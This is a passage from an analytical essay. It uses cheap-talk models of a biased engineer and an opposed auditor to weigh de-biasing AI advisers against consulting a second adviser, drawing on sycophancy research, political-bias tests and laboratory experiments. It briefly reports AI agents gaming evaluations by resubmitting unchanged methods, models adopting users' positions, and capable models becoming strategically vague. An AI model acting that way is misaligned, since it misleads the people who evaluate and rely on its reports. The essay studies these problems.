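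*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) found the same link in frontier models. Models that adopted a user's position more often also adopted a reliable source's position more often, and simple remedies, such as an instruction not to be sycophantic, tended to reduce both. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages* identifies a measurement problem. The number of changed answers depends both on how strongly a user's claim influences the model and on how firmly the model held its first answer, and the later stages of training mostly change the second. A model may therefore change fewer answers because it is more confident, even though the user's opinion influences it about as much as before.

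To avoid overshooting, A3 includes conversations in which the user correctly points out a mistake. In new test conversations of this kind, the trained Qwen model was wrongly defensive only 1.1 percent of the time. Overshooting is therefore avoidable, at least in a small model and in cases like those used in training, but a developer who counts only sycophantic answers will not notice when it happens.

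Other skills may suffer less visibly. Anthropic's summary of the automated research says the fixes did not degrade capabilities, but the paper's appendix supports a weaker claim. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that caused a statistically clear drop in knowledge, arithmetic or instruction-following, but their samples were so small that a drop in instruction-following of up to about 11 to 13 points could pass. Instruction-following scores fell for all ten reported fixes, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. No single drop is conclusive, but drops in all ten are unlikely to be due to chance, even though some of the fixes started from the same model.

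### Who decides what counts as unbiased

The developer may itself be biased. If it believes that bridges should cost half a million more than they need to, it will train the engineer until he agrees, and he will then pass its tests for bias. This is a practical concern for political questions. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic publicised its work on neutrality as the Trump administration was stepping up a campaign against "woke AI". Developers therefore have a commercial and political interest in which answers count as neutral. OpenAI and Anthropic each wrote its own definition of bias, built its own test, and used one of its own models as the main grader.

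Outsiders can check some of this because Anthropic published its test. When GPT-5 graded a sample of the answers, it agreed with Claude's grades on even-handedness 92 percent of the time. Human graders in a similar exercise agreed only 85 percent of the time. Claude also graded two competitors' models slightly above Anthropic's own. Still, two graders can make the same mistakes, and Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* notes that GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of answers even-handed when one of them sounded neutral but did not do what the user had asked.

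Another way to check for bias is to ask users. Harrison (2025) describes a study by Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford, and two co-authors, in which both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning slant in how popular models discussed contested topics. Agreement across party lines is better evidence of a slant than a complaint from either side alone, though the study still measured perception. Anthropic says there is no agreed definition of political bias.

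Automated training could make a developer's mistakes harder to find. Chen and colleagues caught their agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. None of the methods they reported came from this cheating. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, warns that when agents work under pressure to get results, the errors that remain will tend to be those human reviewers are least likely to catch.

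The case for de-biasing is strongest where somebody can check the answer, because the developer's own views matter less there. For example, others can check whether a model gives up a correct sum because the user objects, or what it leaves out of a report on a task they can inspect. On abortion or gun control, however, a lower bias score shows only that the model has moved closer to its developer's idea of balance.

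## How much de-biasing a second expert replaces

Reducing one expert's bias and adding a second expert with the opposite bias can both improve advice, but it is hard to say which improves it more. One way to compare them is to calculate how small a lone expert's bias would have to be to leave the same loss as two opposed experts. The conversions below are simple arithmetic on the published loss formulas, and the articles do not include this comparison.

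### Both remedies on one scale

Consulting the engineer alone leaves the official with a loss of 0.0278. Adding the auditor and asking each man one question lowers it to 0.0161. A lone expert whose bias is somewhat below 1/12 can report three intervals, which gives a loss of 1/108 + 8b²/3, where b is the bias. That loss equals 0.0161 when b is about 0.051. Adding the auditor therefore reduces the official's loss as much as training that cuts the engineer's padding from 1 million to about 610,000.

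| Arrangement, with biases of 1/12 in size | Loss | Lone adviser's bias with the same loss | Cut in bias it replaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| All advice ignored (babbling) | 0.0833 | 1/4 or more (3 million or more) | none |
| Engineer alone | 0.0278 | 0.083 (1 million) | none |
| Engineer and auditor, one question each | 0.0161 | 0.051 (610,000) | 39% |
| Both at once, official ignores them if they disagree | 0.0031 | 0.0093 (110,000) | 89% |
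| Auditor first, engineer may overrule him | 0.0004 | 0.0012 (14,000) | 98.6% |
| Full revelation | 0 | 0 | 100% |

Consulting the same two experts, with the same biases, can replace anything from a modest amount of training to more than any developer could hope to do, depending on how the official responds to their reports and what they expect her to do. In the semi-revealing equilibrium, where the engineer may overrule the auditor, a lone engineer would match the pair only if his bias were cut to 1/72 of its present size.

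That ratio is so large because a lone expert's loss is roughly b/3, while the pair's loss is 2b³/3. A lone expert matches the pair when his bias is about 2b³, so training has to divide his initial bias b by about 1/(2b²). For an engineer who starts with padding of half a million, the divisor is 288. The smaller the initial bias, the larger the divisor needed to match a second expert, although there is also less to gain.

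Longer conversations with the engineer are a poor substitute for the auditor. The official could talk to him over several rounds, or have him report to a neutral mediator who recommends a budget. Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues (2009), in *Mediation, arbitration and negotiation*, proved that no such procedure brings the loss below b(1 − b)/3. For the engineer, this limit is 0.0255, and cutting his bias by 6 percent would achieve the same loss. The occasionally garbled channel that Blume, Board and Kawamura designed reaches this limit, as do two rounds of plain talk when the bias is at most 1/8.

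### Letting the expert decide

The official could also let the engineer set the budget instead of asking for advice, for a loss of b², or 0.0069. For the engineer's advice to do as well, his bias would have to fall by 75 percent, to about 250,000. Delegation requires no training to reduce his bias. It also produces a smaller loss than asking the engineer and the auditor one question each, though its loss is still 18 times that of the semi-revealing equilibrium.

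Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, found that delegation beats communication as long as the conflict of interest is not too large relative to the decision maker's uncertainty. On the official's scale of 12 million, delegating to the engineer beats consulting him alone until he wants about 3.5 million extra, by which point his advice is already useless.

Her uncertainty matters as much as the engineer's bias. Suppose she knows that the repair costs between 4 and 7 million. If she approves 5.5 million without asking anybody, her expected squared error is 0.75 (in millions squared). If the engineer decides, it is 1, so she should keep the decision. His advice alone wouldn't help her, because his bias of 1 million is a third of the remaining range. But adding an auditor with the opposite bias can still help. If the auditor speaks first and the engineer may overrule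 him, the error falls to 0.22.

Goltsman and colleagues also worked out the best form of delegation in the uniform model. The official should let the engineer choose any budget up to a cap of 1 − b, here 11 million. They allowed for rules that pick budgets partly at random and found that none does better. The loss is

b² − 4b³/3,

or 0.0062 for the engineer. Under this rule, repairs that cost more than 10 million all get 11 million, exactly as in the semi-revealing equilibrium. The auditor's extra contribution is to remove the engineer's margin of 1 million from every cheaper repair.

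Delegation requires the official not to change the engineer's decision. When he sets a budget of 6 million, she can infer that the repair costs 5 million, and she will want to cut the budget to that amount. If he expects that, he will ask for more, and they return to cheap talk. Dessein found that even keeping a right of veto typically lowers the decision maker's expected payoff unless the conflict of interest is extreme.

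He also identified cases in which she should delegate to an intermediary, but this example isn't one of them, at least if the intermediary is a deputy who wants half a million extra. The engineer would tell the deputy more than he tells her, but the deputy would add his own margin. The loss would be 0.0156, more than twice the loss when the engineer decides.

De-biasing reduces the loss much faster when the expert decides than when he only advises, because the loss is b² in the first case and b/3 in the second. To match the semi-revealing equilibrium, an engineer who sets the budget himself must cut his padding by 76 percent, to about 240,000, while one who only advises must cut it by 98.6 percent. Much of the pair's large advantage in the table therefore comes from limiting the lone expert to advising.

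These figures assume that the official knows how biased the trained engineer still is. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) models a training procedure by the belief it leaves the developer with about an AI's bias. This belief has a mean and a variance, and the variance may be large if nobody understands the procedure well. When the AI decides freely, the expected loss is the squared mean plus the variance. An engineer who certainly pads by 1 million therefore causes the official the same expected loss as one who is equally likely to pad or shave by 1 million, even though the second engineer's mean bias is zero. Training that lowers the mean but raises the variance may fail to reduce the expected loss.

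The case for delegation also applies to one kind of decision at a time. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) proves that handing an AI every decision is rational only if its values are almost perfectly aligned with the delegator's. Handing over a particular type of problem can be rational even with moderate misalignment, if the AI's better information or wider reach brings enough benefit. An official who lets the engineer set repair budgets is delegating one type of problem, so the weaker requirement applies.

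### Where the remedies compete and where they reinforce each other

There is little reason to de-bias the engineer if the auditor speaks first. When the official consults the engineer alone, cutting his bias lowers her loss by about a third of the cut. (The curve has a kink at exactly 1/12, where a third interval becomes possible. A small cut from there lowers her loss by 4/9 of its size, while the slope just above 1/12 is only 1/6.) When the auditor speaks first, the gain per unit is 2b², or 1/72 at b = 1/12. Halving the engineer's bias lowers her loss by 0.0139 if he is the only adviser and by 0.0003 if the auditor speaks before him.

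As long as the auditor is biased in the opposite direction from the other expert and speaks first, the size of his bias does not affect the loss, so de-biasing him instead gains nothing.

When experts are very biased, adding a second one makes de-biasing the first more valuable rather than replacing it. Cutting a lone expert's bias from 1/2 to 1/4 gains nothing, because his advice is useless at either level. If an extremist with the opposite bias speaks before him, the same cut reduces the loss from 0.0833 to 0.0104.

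The next table gives the value of adding an opposed first speaker, which is the loss when the official consults the engineer alone minus the loss in the semi-revealing equilibrium.

| Engineer's bias | Extra he wants | Value of an opposed first speaker |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 6 million | 0 |
| 2/5 | 4.8 million | 0.041 |
| 1/3 | 4 million | 0.059 |
| 1/4 | 3 million | 0.073 |
| 1/5 | 2.4 million | 0.056 |
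| 1/12 | 1 million | 0.027 |
| 1/24 | 0.5 million | 0.014 |

A second expert is most valuable when the bias is 1/4, the point at which a lone expert becomes useless. Reducing a larger bias toward 1/4 makes the second expert more valuable, so the two remedies are complements, but reducing it further makes the second expert less valuable, so they become substitutes. A developer with a badly biased model could therefore start training it to be less biased and plan to add a second expert, even if training alone would never make the model informative.

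How much a second expert reduces the benefit of de-biasing depends on the equilibrium. If the official asks the engineer and the auditor one question each, halving both biases lowers the loss from 0.0161 to 0.0109. This reduction of 0.0052 is still more than a third of what halving the engineer's bias would achieve if he were the only expert. But with only three possible answers, the loss never falls below 0.0093, even if both men are unbiased.

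If the parties can reach full revelation, de-biasing has no value as long as the sizes of the two biases sum to at most 1/2. Above that limit, de-biasing can make full revelation possible. For example, an engineer and an auditor who lean 3.6 million in opposite directions exceed the limit, but training that reduces the engineer's bias to 2.4 million brings them just within it.

Delegation can also do better than consulting two opposed experts. If the official ignores both reports whenever they disagree, as in Gilligan and Krehbiel's open-rule equilibrium, the loss from consulting the pair is 16b³/3. Letting the engineer decide gives a smaller loss once each expert's bias exceeds 2.25 million, or 1.8 million with the cap on his budget.

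### Whether a lone AI adviser is that vague

All the savings so far depend on the engineer hiding as much as the theory predicts, and language models may not do that. In *Truthful AI Advisors*, Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) put eight models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, in the engineer's place. Each model saw the state, a bias of up to 0.12 and its payoff rule, then sent one message to the decision maker.

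The models almost always reported a figure equal to the state plus their bias, rather than an interval. At a bias of 0.01, 99.5 percent of the reports were within 0.002 of that sum. A decision maker who knows the bias can subtract it from their reports. At a bias of 0.12, the reported losses imply that this would leave her with a loss of about 0.002, compared with 0.035 in the most informative equilibrium. Telling the models to maximise their own payoff made almost no difference.

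If deployed advisers behaved like this, a known and steady bias would hardly matter, and the official would not need more training or an auditor. But Hasani Balyani and colleagues assigned the bias in the prompt, so their results do not describe biases that a model acquires in training. Their simulated decision maker also learned the right correction from messages whose true states were known. An official who has never seen the true costs would not know how much to subtract.

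The models' openness may not last either. When the instructions mentioned how many intervals the equilibrium has, the reasoning models named a correct interval in 20 to 99 percent of their messages, while the other models almost never did. So the more capable models can be strategically vague, and if a company trained a model to win favorable decisions from people who correct for its bias, that training could reward vagueness.

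### Adding the costs

To choose between the remedies, the official has to put a price on her errors. Suppose a budget that is off by 1 million costs the public 100,000, and one that is off by 2 million costs 400,000, in line with the squared loss. Relying on the engineer's advice alone then costs an average of 400,000 per bridge. Adding the auditor reduces this to about 232,000 if she asks each man one question, and to about 5,600 in the semi-revealing equilibrium. She should therefore be willing to pay the auditor up to about 168,000 per bridge if she expects the first outcome, and about 394,000 if she expects the second.

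Those limits hold only if she would otherwise take the engineer's advice and decide for herself. If she would otherwise let him decide, subject to the cap of 11 million, her errors cost just 89,000. The auditor is then worth at most 83,000, or nothing if she can ask each expert only one question.

Training adds a cost that the official, or the developer, pays once. Write b′ for the engineer's bias after training, C(b′) for the cost of getting it there, n for the number of decisions that use the trained engineer, and p for the auditor's fee per decision. With all costs in the units of the loss, the total per decision is

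- b′/3 + C(b′)/n if the engineer advises alone,
- b′² + C(b′)/n if he decides,
- 2b′³/3 + C(b′)/n + p if the auditor speaks first and the engineer may overrule him.

De-biasing presumably gets harder as the bias shrinks. Suppose each halving of the remaining bias costs another 1 million and the auditor charges 50,000 per bridge. The table shows the total cost in millions when the official chooses the best number of halvings in each case.

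| Bridges | Engineer advises alone | Engineer decides | Auditor speaks first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| 100 | 6.3 | 2.6 | 5.6 |
| 1,000 | 9.6 | 4.4 | 51.7 |

For a few bridges, the auditor is the cheapest remedy, and training isn't worth starting. He remains cheaper up to about 115 bridges if the engineer only advises, but only up to about 33 if the engineer decides. For 1,000 bridges, his fees far exceed the other costs.

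An AI auditor would change the last column. If it cost 100 per bridge instead of 50,000, the best plan for 1,000 bridges would be to hire the auditor and halve the engineer's bias once, for a total of 1.8 million. Building the auditor could then cost up to about 2.6 million before letting the engineer decide became cheaper. Building it might also be easier than de-biasing the engineer, because a first speaker has to lean the right way but the size of the lean doesn't matter. Common training may prevent the auditor from leaning the right way.

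These results all depend on the equilibrium. If the official can ask each adviser only one question, her errors cost at least 133,000 per bridge, no matter how well both are trained or how little the auditor charges. She would do better to let the engineer decide, even with his full bias.

The cost of training is the other big unknown. Cheap automated searches by Chen, Wen and Kirchner closed 26 percent of the gap to a perfect score for sycophancy and 96 percent for reward hacking. If these percentages were cuts in the bias b, the sycophancy fix would be worth less than an auditor who answers one question, and even the reward-hacking fix would fall short of the 98.6 percent cut that the semi-revealing equilibrium is equivalent to.

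But a test score does not measure the distance between the action an adviser wants and the right one, so nobody can infer b from these results or from the political tests that OpenAI and Anthropic run. The experiments also don't measure how much harder de-biasing becomes as the remaining bias approaches zero, and that range matters most to a developer trying to match a well-run pair of opposed experts.

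## Whether the gains survive errors, unknown biases and bad equilibria

The largest gains from a second expert come from procedures in which the official treats disagreement as proof that somebody lied. Those procedures assume that both experts know the exact cost, that the official knows how biased they are, and that all three interpret the reports the same way. None of these assumptions is quite true in practice, and some of the gains disappear when the assumptions are even slightly wrong.

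### When honest experts disagree

Suppose the engineer and the auditor can each measure the cost only to within 50,000. The repair costs 6 million, and they honestly report 6.05 and 5.95 million. In Krishna and Morgan's equilibrium for simultaneous reports, the official has to respond to such a gap by approving a budget of about 4 or 8 million. She could defend that response when measurements were exact, because honest reports never differed. Now honest reports almost always differ, so she will conclude that the repair costs about 6 million and approve that amount, which leaves small lies unpunished.

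Ambrus and Lu (2013), in *Almost Fully Revealing Cheap Talk with Imperfectly Informed Senders*, cite Battaglini's proof that, for one type of error, two experts with opposing biases cannot reveal everything about a state that varies along a single scale.

The rule that lets the engineer overrule the auditor is just as fragile, because an honest report leaves the engineer exactly indifferent about objecting, so a small measurement error can tip him into it. If the auditor honestly reports 5.95 million and the engineer measures 6.05 million, the engineer estimates the cost at 6 million and wants 7 million. The lowest objection the official accepts is 7.95 million. The engineer objects because that is 0.95 million from what he wants, while the auditor's figure is 1.05 million away. This happens whenever the engineer's measurement is the higher of the two, which is about half the time, and an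 official who knows that will stop following his objections.

Errors also cause problems when both experts lean the same way. If the engineer and the contractor knew the cost exactly, the official could learn it by believing the lower figure. When their estimates contain errors, each man's figure is the lower one about half the time, and in those cases he gains by having raised it a little.

### Dividing the question between two experts

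Ambrus and Lu found a way to get close to full revelation without treating any pair of reports as a lie. It works if the range of possible states is large compared with the biases. The decision maker divides the range into many small intervals and gives each a two-part code, and one expert reports the first part and the other the second.

For the bridge, suppose the two biases are only half a million in each direction. The official cuts the scale into 16 ranges of 750,000 and labels them in this order:

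| Cost in millions | Codes of the four ranges, from low to high |
|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | A1, B2, C3, D4 |
| 3 to 6 | B1, C2, D3, A4 |
| 6 to 9 | C1, D2, A3, B4 |
| 9 to 12 | D1, A2, B3, C4 |

The engineer reports the letter and the auditor reports the number. If the repair costs 4 million, the code is C2 and the official approves 4.125 million, the middle of the C2 range. Both experts tell the truth, because a lie would move the budget further from what each wants. The engineer wants 4.5 million, but a false letter would take the budget to 1.1 million, 7.1 million or 10.1 million. The auditor wants 3.5 million, and the nearest budget he could get with a false number is 1.9 million.

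The official's loss is about 0.0003, compared with 0.0139 if she consulted the engineer alone at this bias. Every combination of letter and number stands for some range, so she never has to hold an implausible belief. With this set of codes, the auditor lies in some cases once his bias exceeds 750,000. On a wider scale, the official could use more and narrower ranges.

Whether the scheme survives errors depends on their type. Ambrus and Lu first consider experts who nearly always see the exact state but very occasionally see a random number instead. The scheme works almost as well with these experts as with error-free ones. But most measurement errors are small and frequent. If the repair costs 4.5 million, the engineer may measure 4.49 and say C, while the auditor measures 4.51 and says 3, so the official hears C3 and approves 1.9 million. An expert whose measurement lies near a boundary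 will want to change his answer to avoid this, and such changes can make the scheme fail even far from the boundary.

Ambrus and Lu offer two remedies for small, frequent errors. In the first, the experts report to a neutral mediator, who deters lies by sometimes inducing a terrible decision when the reports are incompatible. The decision maker then learns both measurements exactly, but the range of states must be unlimited so that the threatened loss can be unlimited too. In the second, the experts talk twice, and one of them begins by announcing where the boundaries between intervals should lie, so that both measurements are sure to fall in the same interval. This needs a large range of states and tighter restrictions on the errors. Ambrus and Lu see their results as procedures for a decision maker to propose, and an engineer and an auditor are unlikely to arrive at such a code by themselves.

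### What survives any small error

Lu (2017), in *Coordination-Free Equilibria in Cheap Talk Games*, asked which equilibria survive if the parties know only that the errors are small and may disagree about their form. In almost every case, the surviving equilibria divide the scale into intervals, and only one expert changes his message at each boundary. This rules out full revelation and also the two-part codes, where both experts have to change their messages at the same point.

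The equilibrium in which the official asks each man one question passes the test. Only the engineer's answer changes at a cost of about 2.67 million, so the two answers never contradict each other. If a small measurement error changes his answer, the official approves 1.33 million instead of 6 million, or the reverse, but at that cost the engineer is almost indifferent between the two amounts.

*Monotonic Cheap Talk* (Lu 2018) narrows the set of equilibria with a different requirement, that higher reports always lead to a higher action, as they would if the decision maker thought she might have misheard one of the experts. In the uniform model, the best such equilibrium uses only the least biased expert on each side, however many are available. For the engineer and the auditor, this is the arrangement with one question each and a loss of 0.0161.

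Lu's conditions from 2017 allow slightly more. Applied to the bridge, they give a best case of five ranges, with boundaries at 0.8, 5.6, 6.4 and 11.2 million and a loss of 0.0107. So if small errors of any form are possible, the pair's advice can remove about 60 percent of the official's loss with the engineer alone, instead of nearly all of it.

This changes two of the comparisons between remedies. If the engineer sets the budget himself, the loss is 0.0069, lower than the pair's advice can achieve under Lu's conditions. Having opposite biases also matters again when the experts report simultaneously, because under Lu's test a second expert who leans the same way and is at least as biased as the first does not help.

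Lu's standard is demanding, since an equilibrium fails if even one plausible form of small error upsets it. Parties who know each other's methods well might sustain a better equilibrium, but they might also do worse, because babbling passes any such test. Gordon, Kartik and colleagues (2022), in *Effective Communication in Cheap-Talk Games*, give some reason not to expect babbling. In their model, players must use monotonic strategies, and under a standard condition only one equilibrium survives when players discard dominated strategies. Players who keep adjusting to one another also reach that equilibrium.

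### Experts with only rough information

Small errors mainly upset procedures that rely on exact agreement. Large errors also weaken an expert's incentive to be honest, because the weight of his report depends on how many others report. *Interested Experts and Policy Advice* (Austen-Smith, 1993), an early study of this case, compares legislatures that consult two specialist committees jointly, consult them in turn, or consult only one.

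Results that hold for perfectly informed experts can change a lot when experts have only rough information. Suppose each expert takes one sample from the bridge, and the chance that the sample is bad equals the cost divided by 12 million. If the official hears from one honest expert, she approves 8 million after a bad sample and 4 million after a good one. A lie moves the budget by 4 million, so an expert who wants up to 2 million extra is better off telling the truth. He reports everything he knows, whereas an expert who knew the exact cost would have to be vague if he had any bias at all.

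Now suppose two experts each take a sample. The official approves 3, 6 or 9 million depending on how many samples they report as bad, so a lie by one expert moves the budget by only 3 million. An expert is honest only if his bias is at most 1.5 million. Two experts with biases of 1.8 million would each be honest if consulted alone, but they cannot both be honest when consulted together. This holds whether they lean the same way or opposite ways, because neither can detect the other's lies.

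With biases of 1 million, up to four such experts can all be honest. Even with four, the official's loss is 0.0278, the same as when she consulted one engineer with that bias who knew the exact cost.

Battaglini's *Policy Advice with Imperfectly Informed Experts* (2004) describes a general trade-off of this kind, between how truthful each expert is and how many experts' signals the decision maker can combine. This trade-off makes full revelation impossible in that model. But the loss from poor communication shrinks towards zero as the experts' signals become more precise. It also shrinks as the number of experts grows, even if each signal is very noisy and all the experts have similar biases, so this benefit does not require opposed experts. Ambrus and Lu point out that Battaglini's positive results assume a decision with several dimensions and a decision maker with no prior idea of where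 the state lies. An official choosing one number between 0 and 12 million meets neither condition.

### When the official does not know the biases

The official also needs to know how biased the engineer is. She overrules the auditor only if the engineer's figure exceeds the auditor's by at least twice the engineer's bias. Suppose she thinks the engineer wants 1 million extra and sets the threshold at 2 million, but he really wants 1.5 million. He will then overturn honest reports, and the budget will end up 2 million too high. If the auditor knows the engineer's real bias, he can prevent the objection by reporting half a million too much.

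If she makes the opposite mistake and sets the threshold at 3 million for an engineer who wants 1 million extra, the auditor can understate the cost by half a million without the engineer objecting. So as long as the experts know each other's biases, the error in the budget equals the official's error in estimating the engineer's bias. She only needs to know the direction of the auditor's bias.

The decision maker could ask the experts how biased they are. *Communicating Bias* (Bhattacharjee, Ghosh and Shekhar, 2024), a preliminary draft from Ashoka University, analyses this. Each expert is either mildly or strongly biased, and only he knows which. He makes a claim about his bias before anyone learns the state. The decision maker then hires one expert, who learns the state and advises her.

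A single expert never reveals his bias in a pure-strategy equilibrium where his advice is useful. A strongly biased expert wants to pass as mildly biased, because the decision maker would then correct less for his bias. She could reward him for admitting his strong bias by letting him convey more detail afterwards. But before the reward is large enough to make him admit it, a mildly biased expert also starts to claim that he is strongly biased.

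With two experts, honest claims about bias become possible because each expert wants the official to hire him. In one example, the biases correspond to 2 and 2.4 million on the bridge's scale. If both experts make the same claim, the official picks one at random and listens to him. If the claims differ, she hires the one who claims the milder bias and ignores his advice. Both types are honest about their biases under this rule, provided between 61 and 81 percent of experts are strongly biased.

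The official loses a lot by gaining this knowledge, because she discards the advice in a third to a half of all cases. Her loss is about 0.070 when about 60 percent of experts are strongly biased. In another of the draft's examples, with the same two possible biases, a single expert hides his bias and her loss is only 0.056.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues add a public lottery that commits the decision maker to sometimes hiring the strongly biased expert and listening to him. They report an example in which this makes her better off than if the biases had stayed hidden. In that example, the biases are 0.072 and 0.2, between 6.8 and 9.2 percent of experts are strongly biased, and strongly biased experts who are not hired do especially badly.

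The example does not seem to work. The draft assumes that an expert with a hidden bias can convey at most two ranges, but by its formula that holds only if more than 11.8 percent of experts are strongly biased. At 8 percent, there is an equilibrium with three ranges, and the official's loss in it is about 0.0261, less than the 0.0269 when the experts reveal their biases. The draft therefore shows that competition can make experts admit their biases, but not that the official gains from it. It also provides little evidence about opposition, since only one expert advises her and the experts in the examples lean the same way. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also cite a 2016 article by Quement, in which consulting more experts of unknown bias makes the decision maker worse off.

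### What people did in the laboratory

In theory, the equilibrium can be anything from babbling to full revelation, so we need experiments to show which one people come close to. Battaglini and colleagues ran the most direct test, with 320 students at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology in the main treatments.

The state was a number from 0 to 100. Experts saw it on a line, together with the action that would suit them best. In some sessions a single expert advised the decision maker, and in others two experts with opposite biases sent messages simultaneously. The biases were either 10 or 20 points, which correspond to 0.1 and 0.2 in the model. With two experts, some sessions used the open rule and others the closed rule, under which the decision maker chose between one expert's proposal and a status quo of 50. Participants kept the same role for 30 rounds, but their partners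 changed at random.

The table compares the average losses with the predictions, on the scale from 0 to 1. With one expert the two theories agree.

| Experts and procedure | Bias | Gilligan and Krehbiel | Krishna and Morgan | Laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One expert, open rule | 0.1 | 0.0308 | 0.0308 | 0.0134 |
| Two opposed, open rule | 0.1 | 0.0053 | 0 | 0.0094 |
| Two opposed, closed rule | 0.1 | 0.0073 | 0.0013 | 0.0131 |
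| One expert, open rule | 0.2 | 0.0608 | 0.0608 | 0.0383 |
| Two opposed, open rule | 0.2 | 0.0427 | 0 | 0.0307 |
| Two opposed, closed rule | 0.2 | 0.0187 | 0.0107 | 0.0368 |

The experts fell far short of fully revealing the state. With two experts under the open rule, doubling the bias tripled the loss, whereas in Krishna and Morgan's equilibrium the loss would have stayed at zero. When the state rose by 10 points, the action rose on average by 8.5 points at the smaller bias and by 6 points at the larger one.

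The experts hardly ever told the truth. In more than 95 percent of cases, the one who wanted a high action named a number above the state and the other named a number below it. They usually exaggerated well past what they wanted, and many said 0 or 100. If both experts had named the action they preferred, they would have been at most 20 points apart at the smaller bias and 40 at the larger one, but the average gaps were 48 and 75.

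Decision makers tended to choose a number near the average of the two messages. That is sensible when both experts exaggerate by similar amounts, but if one says 0 and the other says 100, the average is 50 whatever the state. With the larger bias, decision makers chose a number within half a point of 50 in 10.7 percent of rounds, although the state was that close to 50 in only 0.5 percent. Battaglini and colleagues call this the confusion effect, because people who hear two conflicting reports tend to ignore both. Gilligan and Krehbiel's equilibrium is similar in that disagreement leads to the middle action, but in the laboratory disagreement was normal.

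Lone experts, by contrast, conveyed more information than any equilibrium allows, as earlier experiments had often found. At a bias of 0.1, the loss was less than half of what theory predicted. A second expert therefore had much less to add than predicted. Adding one reduced the loss by 30 percent at the smaller bias and by 20 percent at the larger one, but neither reduction was statistically significant. The tests compared only four groups of participants with four others, so they could easily have missed a real gain of that size.

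Under the closed rule, the results again looked more like Gilligan and Krehbiel's equilibrium than Krishna and Morgan's. The proposer asked for almost exactly what he wanted in 70 percent of rounds at a bias of 0.1 and 53 percent at 0.2. Decision makers got their own best action in only 2 to 3 percent of rounds. Their average loss was lower under the open rule at both biases, but the difference was only marginally significant at 0.1 and not significant at 0.2. Gilligan and Krehbiel's equilibria imply that the closed rule does better at 0.2.

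Battaglini and colleagues repeated the experiment with 233 more participants and kept some groups together for all rounds to give them a better chance of settling on an equilibrium. The main patterns did not change. When the second expert under the closed rule could name an interval instead of a single number, the loss at the smaller bias fell to 0.0075, significantly lower than with a lone expert.

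Other experiments suggest that experts generally exaggerate, but that the gain from consulting two of them may not always be disappointing. Battaglini and colleagues report that Vespa and Wilson (2016) also found experts exaggerating in the direction of their biases, in an experiment with two experts and a decision with several dimensions. But in a simple experiment with several dimensions, Lai, Lim and Wang (2015) found that people made better-informed decisions with two experts than with one. Having several dimensions changes the problem because the decision maker can ask each expert about the matter on which that expert is not biased. Minozzi and Woon (2016) used a single scale and kept the experts' biases private, and their decision makers also averaged the exaggerated messages.

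### How much of the gain to expect

The laboratory results also allow a comparison between the two remedies. For a decision maker with one expert whose bias was 0.2, adding an opposed expert reduced the loss from 0.0383 to 0.0307. Halving the lone expert's bias instead reduced it to 0.0134, and all four groups with the smaller bias did better than all four with the larger one. By simple interpolation, adding the second expert reduced the loss about as much as cutting the first one's bias by 15 percent. In Gilligan and Krehbiel's equilibrium, it would have been equivalent to a cut of about 26 percent, and in Krishna and Morgan's, to removing the bias entirely.

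An official who simply asks two opposed experts for their figures should therefore expect to lose perhaps a fifth to a third less than with one expert, and she may gain nothing. If an error of 1 million costs the public 100,000, as assumed earlier, the gain measured in the laboratory at a bias of 0.1 is about 57,000 per bridge. An auditor who charges 50,000 would then leave the public only about 7,000 better off, although in theory he was worth at least 168,000 even when the engineer's bias was slightly smaller.

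She may do better by choosing a simple procedure and explaining it to everyone beforehand. The students had to work out for themselves what a pair of conflicting numbers meant. If she asks each man only his one question, neither can answer "0" or "100", and three of the four possible pairs of answers have an obvious meaning. In theory this reduces her loss by 42 percent, and small measurement errors do little harm. Battaglini and colleagues tested neither this procedure nor advice given in turn, so it is uncertain how much of the 42 percent reduction she would get.

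## When AI advisers are trained alike

The engineer and the auditor have different reasons to bias their figures, so the official can assume that their biases run in opposite directions. She has less reason to assume this about two AI advisers, because developers train their models on much of the same public text and then refine them by similar methods. If training leaves both advisers biased toward spending too much, as the engineer is, the second adviser's bias will not offset the first's.

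### The same facts, the same mistakes or the same bias

Shared training can give two advisers the same facts, which helps the official. The engineer can object to a 4.5 million figure only because he too knows that the repair costs 5 million. Collina and colleagues' proven guarantee for competing models also requires the models to have the same information.

Common training can also give both advisers the same mistakes. Suppose the engineer and the auditor rely on the same faulty survey, and both believe a 5 million repair will cost 7 million. Their opposite biases still keep each of them from lying, so the official learns exactly what they believe and approves 7 million. She cannot catch the mistake by comparing their reports. An unbiased engineer would also have said 7 million, so a shared mistake adds about as much to her loss whichever remedy she chooses. If such mistakes are typically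 1 million in size, they add about 0.0069 to her loss, which is 18 times the 0.0004 she could otherwise reach by letting the engineer overrule the auditor.

Honest advisers who make the same mistake still agree, so the official can treat disagreement as a sign of dishonesty. If they make different mistakes, the mistakes are easier to notice, but honest reports then differ too, and the official can no longer draw that conclusion. An official who picks advisers with different training to catch mistakes therefore makes lies harder to catch.

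Advisers who share a bias no longer oppose each other. If the second adviser also wants 1 million extra and the two speak in turn, consulting him adds nothing. In theory, the official could have them report at the same time and believe the lower figure, but that works only if each expects the other to be honest. Two copies of one model are more likely to exaggerate by the same amount.

Most studies of similarity among AI models test whether the models go wrong together on questions with known answers. The models have no stake in those answers, so the studies are only indirect evidence about which way a model would steer a decision maker. Studies of political lean and sycophancy come closer to measuring the kind of bias that matters for the official.

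### How often models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest comparison. It covers 349 models' answers to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from a public leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, and 71 models' answers to 14,042 questions from Helm, a leaderboard at Stanford. When two models both got a Hugging Face question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On Helm, they did so 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent at random.

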